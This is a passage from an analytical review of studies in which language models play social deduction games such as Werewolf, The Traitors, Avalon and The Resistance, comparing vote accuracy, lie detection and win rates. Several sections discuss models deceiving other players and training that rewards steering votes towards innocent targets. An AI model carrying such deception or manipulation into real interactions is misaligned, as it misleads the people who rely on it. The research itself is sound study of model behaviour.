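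These examples are more like planned losses than the betrayals in elimination games. A wolf who votes out its partner can still win for both of them, whereas XTFR in Agent Island ended its ally ZJLW's chances by voting against it.

### How well villagers find the wolves

He and colleagues counted 2,082 day votes from 270 games among ten models. Each team was again made up of copies of one model. A village vote was correct if it named a living wolf. A wolf's vote counted as a vote against its partner if it named the partner while the partner was still alive.

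| Model | Village votes that hit a wolf | Chance rate | Wolf votes against the partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 77% | 39% | 0% of 58 |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 41% | 3% of 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67% | 42% | 8% of 62 |
| Gemma3-27B | 65% | 41% | 8% of 65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 63% | 40% | 9% of 66 |
| Gemma3-12B | 59% | 40% | 13% of 62 |
| Gemma3-4B | 36% | 42% | 23% of 74 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37% | 43% | 1% of 74 |
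| Qwen2.5-3B | 35% | 43% | 11% of 85 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16% | 43% | 36% of 74 |

The best two models voted for a wolf nearly twice as often as random voters would, and they improved as the game went on. GPT-5-mini's villagers were right 73% of the time on the first day and 86% on the second. The four smallest models were not reliably better than chance. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy fell from 20% on the first day to 5% on the second, though the second figure comes from only 19 votes. Votes for dead players counted as misses, so some of the low scores may be due to players losing track of who was still alive.

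To find out what made the villagers' votes accurate, He and colleagues replayed the same deals without discussion. The wolves' win rate rose from 56% to 73%, and the win rate of GPT-5-mini's villages fell from 96% to 30%. The Seer still voted against a wolf 60% of the time, but the other villagers' accuracy fell from 53% to 40%, almost exactly what random voting would give.

In a third version, players had a private turn to reason instead of a discussion, and the wolves won 69% of the games. The time to think did not bring back most of the villagers' wins, because they still had no way to hear what the Seer knew. The village's voting bloc seems to form around one informed player, which explains why killing or discrediting the Seer is so valuable to the wolves.

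Discussion also produced most of the differences in rating between models. Without it, the gap between the highest and lowest Werewolf ratings shrank from 725 points to 232, although their ranking hardly changed.

Neither this accuracy nor Foaster's ratings show how the models compare with people. He et al. leave that comparison open, and no model in these games played against a human village.

### Is sparing a partner loyalty or a giveaway?

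GPT-5-mini's wolves never voted against each other in 58 votes. In this version, both wolves can be alive during a vote only when five or six players remain. A wolf voting at random would vote for its partner 25% of the time with five players and 20% with six, so luck doesn't explain the result. Qwen3-1.7B's wolves voted against their partners more often than chance, and Gemma3-4B's did so about as often as chance.

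Qwen3-1.7B's wolves cast 36% of their votes against fellow wolves, but confusion about the roles or the state of the game is a more likely explanation than a ruthless plan, since the model's villagers voted against wolves only 16% of the time. Sparing a partner isn't a reliable sign of skill, because Qwen3-4B did it almost every time and was still one of the worst village players.

GPT-5-mini's reluctance to vote against its fellow wolf is also weak evidence of loyalty. The same model was almost as reluctant to vote against its declared allies in *Survivor* and Dead Last, even though those allies were still its rivals. A wolf that cares only about winning would also usually spare its partner, because the partner brings a second vote and shares the victory.

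Whether the habit gives the wolves away depends on what the village learns after an elimination. Suppose that in the five-player vote, all three villagers vote against one wolf while its partner votes against someone else. The wolf is eliminated and its role is made public. Every villager voted against it, so the one survivor who didn't must be the second wolf. If the partner had joined in, the vote would have been four to one, and nothing in it would have distinguished the partner from the villagers. The partner couldn't have saved the first wolf anyway, because three votes out of five are enough to eliminate a player.

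In a larger group, the clue is weaker but still useful. If villagers vote against a wolf 80% of the time when it is about to be eliminated, and its partners never do, a partner is five times as likely as a villager to withhold that vote. The village would still have to take into account how many villagers there are.

In He and colleagues' games, roles stay hidden after death. Unless the Seer has told them, the villagers can't be sure that they have removed a wolf, so they can't read the voting record in this way. The record may therefore have posed less of a risk to GPT-5-mini. The same habit would be dangerous in Foaster's games, which reveal the role of anyone the village eliminates. Foaster lists sacrificing a partner too readily as a typical fault of smaller models such as GPT-5-mini, which is nearly the reverse of what He and colleagues found.

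A direct test would be to run games with the same role assignments twice, once revealing each eliminated player's role and once hiding it. If GPT-5-mini's wolves vote against doomed partners only when roles are revealed, they are responding to the risk of exposure. If they never do so, they are following a habit that an attentive village could exploit.

### A perfect bloc that often loses

*The Traitors* (Curvo, 2025) gives a secret team more members and its opponents fewer clues. Three of the ten players are traitors, who know each other and use a private channel to choose a victim every night. The other seven, the faithful, know only how many traitors there are and have no Seer. Everyone talks and votes by day, the program breaks ties at random, and each eliminated player's role becomes public. The traitors win when there are as many traitors as faithful.

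Players kept a structured memory of suspicions, alliances and past events, which they updated during the game. All ten players in a game ran on the same model, which was DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o. Each model played ten games, and Curvo calls the results preliminary.

| Measure | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among traitors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreement among the faithful | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
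| Faithful votes that hit a traitor | 56% | 55% | 10% |
| Traitors who survived | 33% | 33% | 93% |
| Faithful who survived | 31% | 29% | 40% |
| Trust stability | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The traitors always voted together, whichever model played them, yet two-thirds of them didn't survive when the players ran on DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4o-mini. After the first night, three traitors face six faithful players, who can easily outvote them if enough agree on a traitor, so the traitors need the faithful to split their votes or choose the wrong person. DeepSeek-V3's faithful players mostly did agree, and more than half of their votes were for traitors.

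GPT-4o's faithful players did both. Their survival figures are consistent with the traitors winning all ten games and losing a member in only two. If the traitors lose nobody, the faithful drop from seven to three after two nights and two wrong votes, and the game ends.

Curvo concludes that GPT-4o is better than the other models at deceiving and worse at detecting deception, and suggests that skill at deception may grow faster than skill at detection. The experiment can't separate the two skills. GPT-4o's traitors played only against GPT-4o's faithful players, so their success could come from persuasive traitors, gullible opponents or both. A faithful voter choosing at random on the first day would hit a traitor 38% of the time, so a score of 10% means that something led these players away from the traitors, possibly the traitors' arguments, a shared habit of suspecting the wrong kind of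 behaviour, or both.

He and colleagues' results are evidence against GPT-4o being generally weak at detection. Its villagers picked a wolf 76% of the time against other models' wolves, nearly matching the best score. But they had a Seer's help, and GPT-4o may do much worse when it has only speeches and votes to judge.

Curvo measures trust stability by how consistently players vote over time, and reports the frequency of vote switching separately. The two numbers add up to exactly 1 for all three models, so they appear to be the same measurement reported in two ways. Players also have to switch their vote whenever the person they voted against leaves the game. DeepSeek-V3's faithful players agreed most often, so they usually got their target eliminated and needed a new one the next day. Their trust stability score of 0.03 may reflect successful coordination more than broken trust.

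### Newer models in 2026

The models in Foaster's ranking date from 2025, and newer ones have since played similar games. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, announced that Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, had added Werewolf to their series of games. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in a ranking dated 22 January 2026. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, credits them with spotting conflicts between what players claimed and how they voted. A village needs that skill against a careful pair of wolves, but a high ranking alone doesn't show that this skill won them their games.

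Clocktower Radio publishes more detail about a related game, Blood on the Clocktower, in which a Good majority faces a smaller Evil team and players have many different special powers. Two models play each other in mirrored games, so each plays both sides. The Good team won 931 of 1,560 games, or 60%.

| Rank | Model | Wins as Good | Wins as Evil | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 83% | 50% | 1737 ± 72 |
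| 2 | Kimi K2.6 | 69% | 62% | 1712 ± 73 |
| 3 | GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 76% | 60% | 1699 ± 57 |
| 4 | GPT-5.5 | 77% | 48% | 1697 ± 70 |
| 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 81% | 45% | 1691 ± 62 |
| 6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% | 1684 ± 77 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 66% | 40% | 1617 ± 70 |
| 22 | GPT-5 mini (medium reasoning) | 52% | 33% | 1386 ± 91 |
| 25 | DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% | 37% | 1218 ± 93 |

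The margins of error of the first six models overlap heavily, so their order could easily change, and none dominates as GPT-5 did in 2025. They also reach similar ratings in different ways. Gemini 3.1 Pro wins 81% of its games as Good and less than half as Evil, while DeepSeek V4 Pro does nearly equally well on both sides.

GPT-5-mini came first among the ten models tested by He and colleagues and fifth of seven in Foaster's ranking, and it is 22nd of 27 on Clocktower Radio. The three rankings use different games and opponents.

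The same leaderboard provides some evidence against Curvo's suggestion that deception outpaces detection. The top five models average 77% as Good and 53% as Evil, while the bottom five average about 25% on each side, so stronger models seem to gain more in the majority than on the secret team. Good players also have to combine their information and agree on a vote, so their scores reflect more than lie detection. But playing Evil depends more on deception, and scores there improve less.

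### What a team's win rate leaves out

These win rates all measure team performance. In Foaster's games and in He and colleagues' games, copies of one model filled every seat on a side, so a win shows that the copies played well together. One brilliant Seer with three followers might win as often as four equally good players. A model that relies on its partners thinking the way it does might also play much worse in a village that included other models.

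Separate ratings for each side keep a model's skill as a wolf from making up for its weakness as a villager, but they don't isolate each player's contribution to the team's result. Individual votes are more informative, but a villager who copies the Seer gets the same credit as one who finds the wolf independently. The Seer may deserve some credit for votes that other players cast. The problem is worse for wolves, because their best work is influencing how villagers vote.

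Researchers could measure one player's contribution by changing the model in one seat. They would play a set of deals with a village of four identical models, repeat the same deals with a different model as the Seer or an ordinary villager, and compare the win rates. Replacing one of the wolves in the same way would show whether a strong wolf can make up for a weak partner or whether the weak one exposes them both.

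If a substitution raised a village's win rate from 45% to 55%, researchers would need about 400 games in each condition to have a good chance of detecting it, assuming the games were independent. Foaster's models played 60 games each, and Curvo's played ten. Pairing the deals, as He and colleagues did in their discussion experiment, could reduce the number of games needed. Researchers would also learn more from each game by counting changes in the other players' votes than by recording only who won.

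## How accusations gather votes, and whether training helps

In Werewolf, players usually change their votes because of an accusation. Suppose a wolf, Mara, tells the village that Ben is a wolf. Her lie gets Ben voted out only if the listeners don't detect it, come to suspect Ben more than her, and vote accordingly.

Researchers have measured each of these steps, mostly in separate experiments with different models. One reason to measure each step is that game results can fail to reflect one at all. Mirakhor (2026) had 21 families of models play more than 8,700 games based on *Among Us*, in which a crew tries to identify hidden impostors, and asked the players for their beliefs at fixed points in each meeting. Ratings based on wins reflected how well the crew detected impostors, but not how well the impostors deceived.

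### Do listeners notice a lie?

*WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) scored lying and lie detection separately in 100 eight-player games with two wolves, a Seer and a Doctor. After every statement, the speaker privately recorded whether the statement was deceptive and in what way, and every other player rated it from 0 (full trust) to 1 (certain deception). Each listener's suspicion score for a speaker is a weighted average of the latest rating (70%) and the previous score (30%). If a villager's suspicion score for Ben was 0.4 and the villager rated his next statement 0.9, the new score would be 0.75.

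Listeners detected deception barely better than chance. When they flagged a statement as deceptive, the speaker had also labelled it deceptive 71–73% of the time. But speakers labelled 69% of all statements deceptive, so random flags would have been right about 69% of the time. Suspicion scores were hardly more informative. In a random pair of one deceptive and one honest statement, the deceptive one would have the higher score only 55–58% of the time.

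The labels are also a poor measure of lying. Villagers labeled 71% of their own statements deceptive, nearly the same share as the wolves (76%), because they counted hedging and cautious omissions as deception. A villager's true accusation could therefore get the same label as Mara's lie if the villager withheld part of its reasoning.

In Agarwal and colleagues' study, listeners flagged 58% of omissions, 40% of fabrications and 51% of the statements that speakers had labelled truthful. These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that listeners miss omissions but catch fabrications.

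Players with secrets drew suspicion even when they were on the village's side. Villagers' average suspicion was 54% for the Seer and 46% for the wolves. Suspicion of the Seer fell from 57% to 49% after it revealed what it knew, so a Seer who waits to reveal it is an easier target.

These numbers may be unreliable because the paper's totals conflict. The abstract reports 7,320 statements and deception in 31% of the wolves' turns, but the results section reports only 324 statements, which matches ten games at the stated average of 32.4 per game. The paper also doesn't name the model that played. Its method of scoring speakers and listeners separately is more useful than its results so far.

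### What an accusation does to the accuser and the accused

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured how an accusation changes a model's view of the accuser and the accused. They generated 200 seven-player games and marked 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or directly accused another. They gave each of 40 open-weight models the view of a surviving village-side player. Each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf), read the message, and reported how much its view of each had changed, also from −3 to +3.

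On average, models moved a player 0.98 points towards the wolf side after a direct accusation from a villager, and 0.74 points after one from a wolf. Softer suspicions had about half the effect or less. Accusing someone usually helped the accuser's own standing. After a direct accusation, models moved the accuser towards the village side, by 0.51 points for villagers and 0.34 points for wolves. Mara would therefore benefit both from Ben looking worse and from looking better herself.

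How much a wolf's accusation matters depends on the size of the model. Before the accusation, models with up to 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) rated true wolves 0.80 points more wolf-like than true villagers. A wolf's direct accusation shifted the ratings of the wolf and its target by 1.17 points in the wolf's favour, enough to make an average villager seem more wolf-like than an average wolf. Among models with at least 30 billion parameters, the starting gap was about 1.3 points and the accusation closed it by only 0.74 points. This comparison assumes that a point of belief is equivalent to a point of change for the models.

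The larger models also made better use of earlier distrust. The table covers cases where the accuser was a wolf, and combines suspicions with direct accusations. Positive numbers are moves towards the wolf side.

| Model size (parameters) | Accused, if observer trusted accuser | Accused, if observer distrusted accuser | Accuser, if trusted | Accuser, if distrusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion | +0.72 | +0.30 | −0.58 | −0.56 |
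| 5–9 billion | +1.18 | +0.26 | −0.73 | −0.71 |
| 10–29 billion | +0.97 | +0.15 | −0.32 | +0.18 |
| 30 billion or more | +1.00 | −0.12 | −0.43 | +0.47 |

The smallest models gave a distrusted wolf nearly as much credit for accusing someone as they gave a trusted wolf. To the largest models, an accusation from a distrusted wolf made the wolf look worse and its target look slightly more innocent.

Models believe trusted wolves as readily as trusted villagers (0.96 points against 0.94), which Yang and colleagues treat as a weakness. But the observer can't see anyone's role, so it has little reason to treat accusations from two equally trusted speakers differently. Any mistake lies in how the wolf came to be trusted. A clearer fault is that trusted accusers gained still more trust by accusing someone, since wolves can accuse as easily as villagers.

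The study has other limits. The models read logs of finished games and could see their earlier ratings, which may have anchored the new ones. The largest model had 120 billion parameters, and none was a closed model from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The observers also didn't vote, so the experiment can't show whether their ratings would have led to an elimination like Ben's.

### From belief to vote

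A player might not vote for the person it suspects most. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a program to track how likely each player was to hold each role in nine-player Werewolf, and gave the players those estimates. Over 200 pairs of games with matching random seeds, the village side's win rate rose from 20.5% to 39.0%.

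Gao and colleagues leave open what caused the gain, because two results make it unclear whether better beliefs produced better votes. The players' actions matched the program's estimates only about 21% of the time, while a player voting at random would pick any one suspect one time in eight with nine players left and one time in four with five left. Giving the estimates only to the wolves also helped the village more than giving them only to the village. Part of the gain may come from a weak baseline, because the players without estimates still received a prompt built around beliefs, with the content removed.

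In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu studied voting in 90,720 four-player games with nine models. Three players receive the same secret word and the fourth, the impostor, receives a related one. All four describe their words and then vote on who the impostor is. Fu reports a correlation of about 0.87 between a player's centrality in the vote network and its "coalition efficiency", and treats position in the network as the best explanation of a player's influence.

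A vote network represents each player as a point and each vote as an arrow from the voter to its target. *Centrality* means how well connected a point is, and "coalition efficiency" presumably means how well a player turns shared votes into results. Fu's abstract gives no formula for either, so the example here uses simple versions. A player's centrality is the share of the other three players who vote for the same target. Its coalition efficiency is the share of games in which its target is eliminated.

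Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal have the word "lake" and Dee has "sea". Dee mentions salt, and Ana accuses her. *Exploring Large Language Models for Word Games* (2025) records the votes in a similar game as a grid with a row for each voter and a column for each target, and the player with the largest column total decides the result. Here Dee has two votes, and Ben and Cal have one each:

| Voter | Target | Others with the same target | Centrality | Coalition efficiency |
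|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Dee | Ben | 1/3 | 1 |
| Ben | Dee | Ana | 1/3 | 1 |
| Cal | Ben | None | 0 | 0 |
| Dee | Cal | None | 0 | 0 |

The two measures are perfectly correlated in this game because both count votes for the same target. When the player with the most votes leaves, a voter is more likely to see its target leave if others vote for that target too. The correlation doesn't show that Ana persuaded Ben, who may have noticed the salt himself.

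If all four players ignored the discussion and voted at random, with ties settled by a random draw, the correlation between these two measures would still be about 0.76. A correlation of 0.87 would then be mostly a product of the voting rule. Other definitions would give a different figure. If centrality meant votes received, for example, Dee would be the most central player in a game she lost. Showing influence would require comparing Fu's 0.87 with the correlation in games whose votes had been randomly reassigned.

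In the same games, impostors won between 27.8% and 69.0% of the time, depending on the model. If an impostor wins whenever another player is voted out, it would win 75% of the time under random voting, so even the highest rate suggests that players learned something from the descriptions. Speaking in the middle or late reduced an impostor's chance of winning by only about 1 percentage point. Players who were told about their teams coordinated less successfully than players who weren't.

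### When a united vote helps an opponent

A group can agree on a target and still lose by voting that player out. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) adds a Jester to a game with six villagers, a Doctor and two wolves. The Jester wins only if the others vote it out, and then everyone else loses, so it tries to attract the accusations that a wolf tries to avoid.

Mittal used the *WOLF* program but removed the Seer, so the village had no reliable source of information. Players vote publicly and give reasons, the accused defend themselves, and everyone votes again. A player leaves the game only if more than half of the surviving players vote against it.

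GPT-4.1's wolves helped vote the Jester out on the first day in 13 of 20 games, even though the prompts for the other roles warned that a suspicious player might be the Jester. Across 60 games with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, the Jester won 55%, the village 37% and the wolves 8%.

The wolves' votes greatly affect how many villagers must vote against the Jester to eliminate it. If the wolves kill a villager on the first night, nine players remain and elimination takes five votes. If both wolves vote against the Jester, only three of the six surviving villagers (counting the Doctor) have to join them. If the wolves refuse, five of the six must agree, assuming the Jester doesn't vote for itself.

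The wolves should also be careful because they know each other, so a suspicious player outside their pair must be the Jester or an innocent villager. The Jester's suspicion scores were about as high as the wolves', between 0.65 and 0.81, while villagers and the Doctor scored between 0.22 and 0.51. A wolf who saw a score of 0.75 for anyone but its partner had good reason to suspect that player was the Jester.

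Villagers have a harder problem because they can't rule out the wolves in the same way. When another model read the finished games and guessed everyone's role, it identified the Jester 25% of the time, no better than random guessing among the four roles. The villagers may therefore have erred more because they lacked evidence than because they failed to think about the Jester's goal.

To check that the Jester was responsible, Mittal replaced it with another villager in a set of GPT-4.1 games. The village won all 11, compared with 35% of matching games that included a Jester. GPT-4.1's wolves never won the games without a Jester, so they had few wins to lose by voting for it. The Jester mostly hurt the village, which otherwise won by following its suspicions.

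### Advice that models write for themselves

Some researchers have tried to improve play by giving the model written advice, without changing the model itself. In half of Mittal's 60 games, the model wrote down lessons after each game for the next Jester. The Jester's wins out of ten games rose from three to seven for DeepSeek and from four to six for Llama, but fell from seven to six for GPT-4.1. With ten games per condition, any of these changes could be luck. Better evidence comes from a larger set of GPT-4.1 games with roles reassigned each time, in which the Jester won 63% of 32 games without the lessons and 93% of 30 with them.

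The gain came from managing suspicion. DeepSeek's lessons, for example, included looking like a wolf by voting against someone other than the main suspect, but only after that suspect had gone, to avoid looking like a villager. These lessons worked within one game and role, and Mittal didn't test whether one model could use another's.

He and colleagues tried a broader version of the idea, in which models played against themselves, reflected on the games and wrote strategy playbooks. The results were mixed across models and games, and the team concludes that prompting alone doesn't reliably improve social play.

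One reason may be that advice on persuasion can make a confused player play worse. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) told village-side Werewolf players to keep track of who might hold each role, to plan how to change other players' beliefs or actions, or to do both.

| Model | No extra instructions | Track roles | Plan influence | Both |
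|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24% | 32% | 33% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15% | 16% | 17% | 23% |
| Qwen3-4B | 21% | 30% | 12% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B | 19% | 21% | 21.5% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 14% | 18% | 16% | 19% |

The numbers are village win rates. Every model did best when instructed both to track roles and to plan influence, but Qwen3-4B's wins fell by almost half when it planned influence without tracking roles. Persuading the village to agree on an innocent target is harmful, and may be worse than leaving the votes scattered.

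### Training on wins and training on separate skills

Zhang and colleagues also trained the models with reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a model plays many games and rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. At first they rewarded only winning. One player learned while the others stayed fixed. In Werewolf, the learner's average reward peaked at about 0.88 but ended at about 0.38. In One Night Werewolf, a short version with a single vote, the reward ended close to where it started.

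Rewarding a model for winning gives it little guidance on what to change. A villager can make a sound accusation and lose because the others ignore it, or accuse an innocent player and win because another player corrects the mistake. The clearest exception was the Assassin in Avalon, who can win at the end by identifying one hidden opponent. Its reward depended heavily on that single guess, and it improved steadily while writing shorter and shorter messages.

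The researchers then rewarded particular skills. The gains below compare performance early and late in training, and the ranges cover five models.

| Skill | What the model had to do | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Name the wolves from a Werewolf transcript | 9 to 21 points |
| Steering votes | Draw votes to a player who isn't the wolf in One Night Werewolf | 2 to 29 points |
| Winning approval | Get other players to accept or reject a team in Avalon | 11 to 21 points |

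Training helped most with identifying wolves when there was more evidence to read. In one set of Werewolf games, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's F1 score for naming the wolves from 0.42 to 0.53 on the first day and from 0.34 to 0.75 on the third. F1 penalises both missed wolves and false accusations. The trained model was therefore making better use of the accumulated votes and claims, as a village needs to do when it judges an accusation like Mara's.

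The vote-steering result is weaker evidence of persuasion. The learner played the Minion, who knows who the wolf is and wants to protect it. The learner chose its own target and earned a reward when others voted for that player, so it could have learned either to persuade the other players or to pick someone they already suspected. Both would help its team. The wolf side's win rate rose by 48 points for DeepSeek-7B, but by only 4 to 17 points for the other four models.

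The Avalon test separates these possibilities because other players voted on a proposed team both before and after reading the learner's message. After training, more of them moved in the direction the learner wanted, so the message must have had some effect. An earlier study by Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, similarly trained crew members in a game based on *Among Us* by rewarding speakers based on how they changed the chance that their listeners would vote out the true impostor. These speakers get no reward for uniting the crew against an innocent player, which is what Zhang and colleagues' Minion is rewarded for.

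### Do the gains transfer?

In full games, Zhang and colleagues trained one model to play every player on the village side. They rewarded it for identifying roles, coordinating votes and moving the group towards useful targets, and kept the win rate as a separate check. In nine-player Werewolf, the village's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%.

The trained village also did well against wolves played by other models. In 100 games against each, it won 96% against Qwen3-4B, 94% against Qwen3.7-Max and 72% against Kimi-K2.5. It voted out between 62% and 91% of the wolves, so most of its success came from the daytime votes. Zhang and colleagues don't report how an untrained village performs against each of these opponents, so the size of the gain from training is uncertain for any one of them.

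Raters who saw the complete games, including the hidden roles, also preferred the trained village. On a five-point scale, its average score for strategy rose from 1.21 to 2.38, and its score for influence and coordination rose from 1.54 to 2.70. Its score for playing like a person rose only from 1.64 to 2.00, which could be due to chance. The researchers describe the raters as invited people, but they treat Qwen3.7-Plus as an evaluator in one of their checks, so it is unclear how many ratings came from people.

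These tests show transfer to new opponents within the same game, but not whether a model trained on Werewolf would play Avalon better or be better at keeping allies in *Survivor*. They also provide little evidence about concealment, because the trained players were all on the village side. The Minion learned to draw votes away from a wolf. In the experiments that rewarded only winning, the learner sometimes played a wolf, but its average reward combined all its roles, so it doesn't show whether the model got better at hiding.

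It is also unclear whether the trained villagers could persuade other models. They were copies that had trained together, so they may have learned to follow one another's habits, which would raise their measured influence without making their arguments more convincing to others. Placing one trained villager among untrained ones would show whether its accusations still gather votes.

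## Avalon, The Resistance and Secret Hitler: voting on who may act together

A successful accusation in Werewolf removes a player from the game. In The Resistance, Avalon and Secret Hitler, players seldom or never leave, and they vote mainly on who may act for the group. A leader proposes a team, everyone votes on it, and an approved team then acts partly in secret. A member of the informed minority who gets onto the team can use the position to work against the majority. The minority therefore needs its members to be chosen, and the majority has to decide whom to trust before it sees what they do.

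### One proposal among five players

The Resistance is the simplest of the three games. With five players, two are spies who know each other, and the other three, the Resistance, know only their own side. There are up to five missions, which need two, three, two, three and three players. The leader proposes a team, the players discuss it, and everyone votes. If the vote fails, the next player becomes leader and proposes a team. If a majority approves, each team member secretly plays a success or fail card. Resistance players must play success, and one fail card makes the mission fail. The first side to win three missions wins the game.

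Five players can form ten different teams of three, and only one of those has no spy. A team picked at random therefore holds a spy 90% of the time. There are also ten possible pairs, three of them clean, so a random pair holds a spy 70% of the time. The odds change for a Resistance player, who knows that it isn't a spy itself:

| Chance that a random team holds a spy | Team of two | Team of three |
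|---|---|---|
| To an outside observer | 70% | 90% |
| To a Resistance player on the team | 50% | 83% |
| To a Resistance player left off the team | 83% | 100% |

The 100% follows from counting. There are only three Resistance players, so any team of three that leaves one of them out must include a spy. The Resistance player left out can reject that team without judging whether anyone else is trustworthy.

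But no player can block a team alone. Approval takes three votes, so if both spies vote yes, all three Resistance players have to vote no to stop it. A leader, however, decides alone whom to propose.

Resistance players who sat out a failed mission may learn little from it. Suppose players 1 and 2 go on the first mission and one fail card turns up. Player 3, who is in the Resistance, began with six possible pairs of spies among the other four players and can now rule out only the pair of players 4 and 5. If player 3 leads the next mission, its best team of three, with players 4 and 5, has a one-in-five chance of containing no spies, up from one in six. Player 2, if innocent, learns much more, because it knows player 1 must be a spy. But it can't prove this to the others, since player 1 can make the same accusation in return.

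### Why Merlin has to hide

Avalon adds two roles to The Resistance. Merlin, on the good side, knows who the evil players are. The Assassin, on the evil side, gets one guess at Merlin's identity if the good side completes three missions, and a correct guess wins the game for evil.

If *p* is the chance that the good side completes its missions and *q* is the chance that the Assassin then finds Merlin, the good side wins with probability

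*p* × (1 − *q*)

In *AVALONBENCH* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023), simple scripted players played 1,000 games. The good side completed three missions in 57% of them. The scripted Assassin guessed at random among the three good players and was right a third of the time, so the good side won 38% of the games.

If Merlin openly named the evil players, the good side could pick clean teams and *p* would approach 1, but so would *q*, and the good side would almost always lose. Hints that raised *p* from 57% to 80% would still help the good side as long as the Assassin guessed right less than 52% of the time. Other good players can help by pretending to have secret knowledge, which gives the Assassin more suspects.

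### The first experiments, in 2023

Light and colleagues then put a language model in one of the five seats, as either an ordinary good player (a Servant) or the Assassin. Scripted players filled the other seats and based their decisions only on mission results. In games with discussion, a language model wrote the scripted players' speeches, but the speeches did not affect those players' decisions.

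| Player in the tested seat | Good side's wins, as Servant | Sides identified, as Servant | Evil side's wins, as Assassin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted player | 38% | 72% | 62% |
| GPT-3.5, no discussion | 11% | 61% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5, with discussion | 22% | 76% | 67% |
| Llama2-7B, with discussion | 13% | 68% | 30% |

In games with discussion, GPT-3.5 identified the players' sides slightly better than the scripted Servant did, but its team won less often. Light and colleagues conclude that it could work out which side players were on but couldn't use that to make good decisions. The gap in wins is only suggestive, because GPT-3.5 played just 30 games in each setting.

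GPT-3.5's success as a talking Assassin should also be read with caution. Its side won only when it named Merlin, never by failing three missions. Light and colleagues suspect that Merlin's speeches, which came from the same kind of model, gave Merlin away. The scripted Minion may also have reduced sabotage, because it left sabotage to the Assassin whenever both were on a mission. If the Assassin then played a success card too, the mission succeeded.

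GPT-3.5 filled all five seats in another 60 games. The evil side won 29 by sabotage and 21 by assassination, and the good side won ten. In the formula, *p* was 52%, close to the scripted players' 57%, but *q* was 68%, about twice theirs. The good side therefore did worse than the scripted players mostly because it failed to protect Merlin.

Evil players also revealed that they were evil, although their instructions told them not to. One Assassin proposed a loyal Servant as a teammate for showing "dedication to the cause of Evil", and the Servant rejected the team.

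In *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation*, Lan, Hu and colleagues (2023) tried to fix such mistakes by having GPT-3.5 players summarise the game so far, analyse the other players' roles and make a plan before acting. The players also rewrote their strategies after each game. In six-player Avalon, they won nine of ten games as the good side and all ten as the evil side. Their opponents also used GPT-3.5, but with a simpler design that Xu and colleagues had built for Werewolf.

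Ten games are too few to show which part of the design helped. Without strategy rewriting, the evil side's wins fell from ten to six, but a gap at least this large would appear about one time in eleven even if rewriting made no difference. The players' deception was also partly scripted. The prompt for Morgana, an evil role, included instructions to pretend to be a loyal servant, recommend herself for quests and make them fail. Lan and colleagues therefore show that GPT-3.5 could follow a plan for infiltrating a team, which is easier than inventing one.

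### Choosing a team and blocking one

He and colleagues provide much better data on the votes. Their collection includes 270 games of The Resistance, in which ten models made 1,265 proposals, again with copies of one model on each side. About three-quarters of the proposals led to a mission. The table shows how seven of the models did on the Resistance side.

| Model | Its own teams that held a spy | Approved, of teams with a spy | Approved, of clean teams |
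|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 43% of 82 | 73% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 46% of 74 | 82% | 93% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53% of 79 | 57% | 74% |
| Gemma3-4B | 69% of 59 | 99% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78% of 102 | 22% | 7% |
| Gemma3-27B | 80% of 74 | 86% | 89% |
| Qwen3-32B | 80% of 65 | 97% | 99% |

A team picked at random would include a spy 79% of the time, given the mix of team sizes in these games. A Resistance leader could cut that to about 65% just by always picking itself and choosing the rest at random. GPT-5-mini's 43% is clearly better than that, so it must have learned something about the other players. GPT-4o-mini's 53% is less convincing. Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-32B did worse than this simple rule, so they either left themselves off their teams or tended to choose spies as partners.

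Yet GPT-5-mini's Resistance players also approved 73% of the teams that held a spy. The two results are compatible because a leader can pick the players it suspects least, while a voter sees a single proposal and has to guess whether the next leader, who may be a spy, would propose a better team. On a first mission with a team of two, even a Resistance player on the team faces a 50% chance that the other member is a spy, so voters who rejected every doubtful team would approve almost none.

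GPT-5-mini approved clean teams 23 percentage points more often than teams with a spy, so its suspicions did affect its votes, but they seldom produced enough rejections to block a team. When both spies vote yes, all three Resistance players must vote no to stop a team. If each independently rejected a bad team 27% of the time, all three would reject it only 2% of the time. Copies of one model probably agree more often than that, but the team will still usually be approved. The 73% approval rate also includes leaders' votes on their own teams, which they presumably approved, so the rate for other players' proposals is probably a little lower.

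A more revealing measure would count only the votes of Resistance players left off a team of three. They can be certain that a spy is on the team, so approving it is usually a clear mistake. A high approval rate would suggest that the model hadn't worked this out, while a low one would suggest that most of the bad approvals came from real uncertainty.

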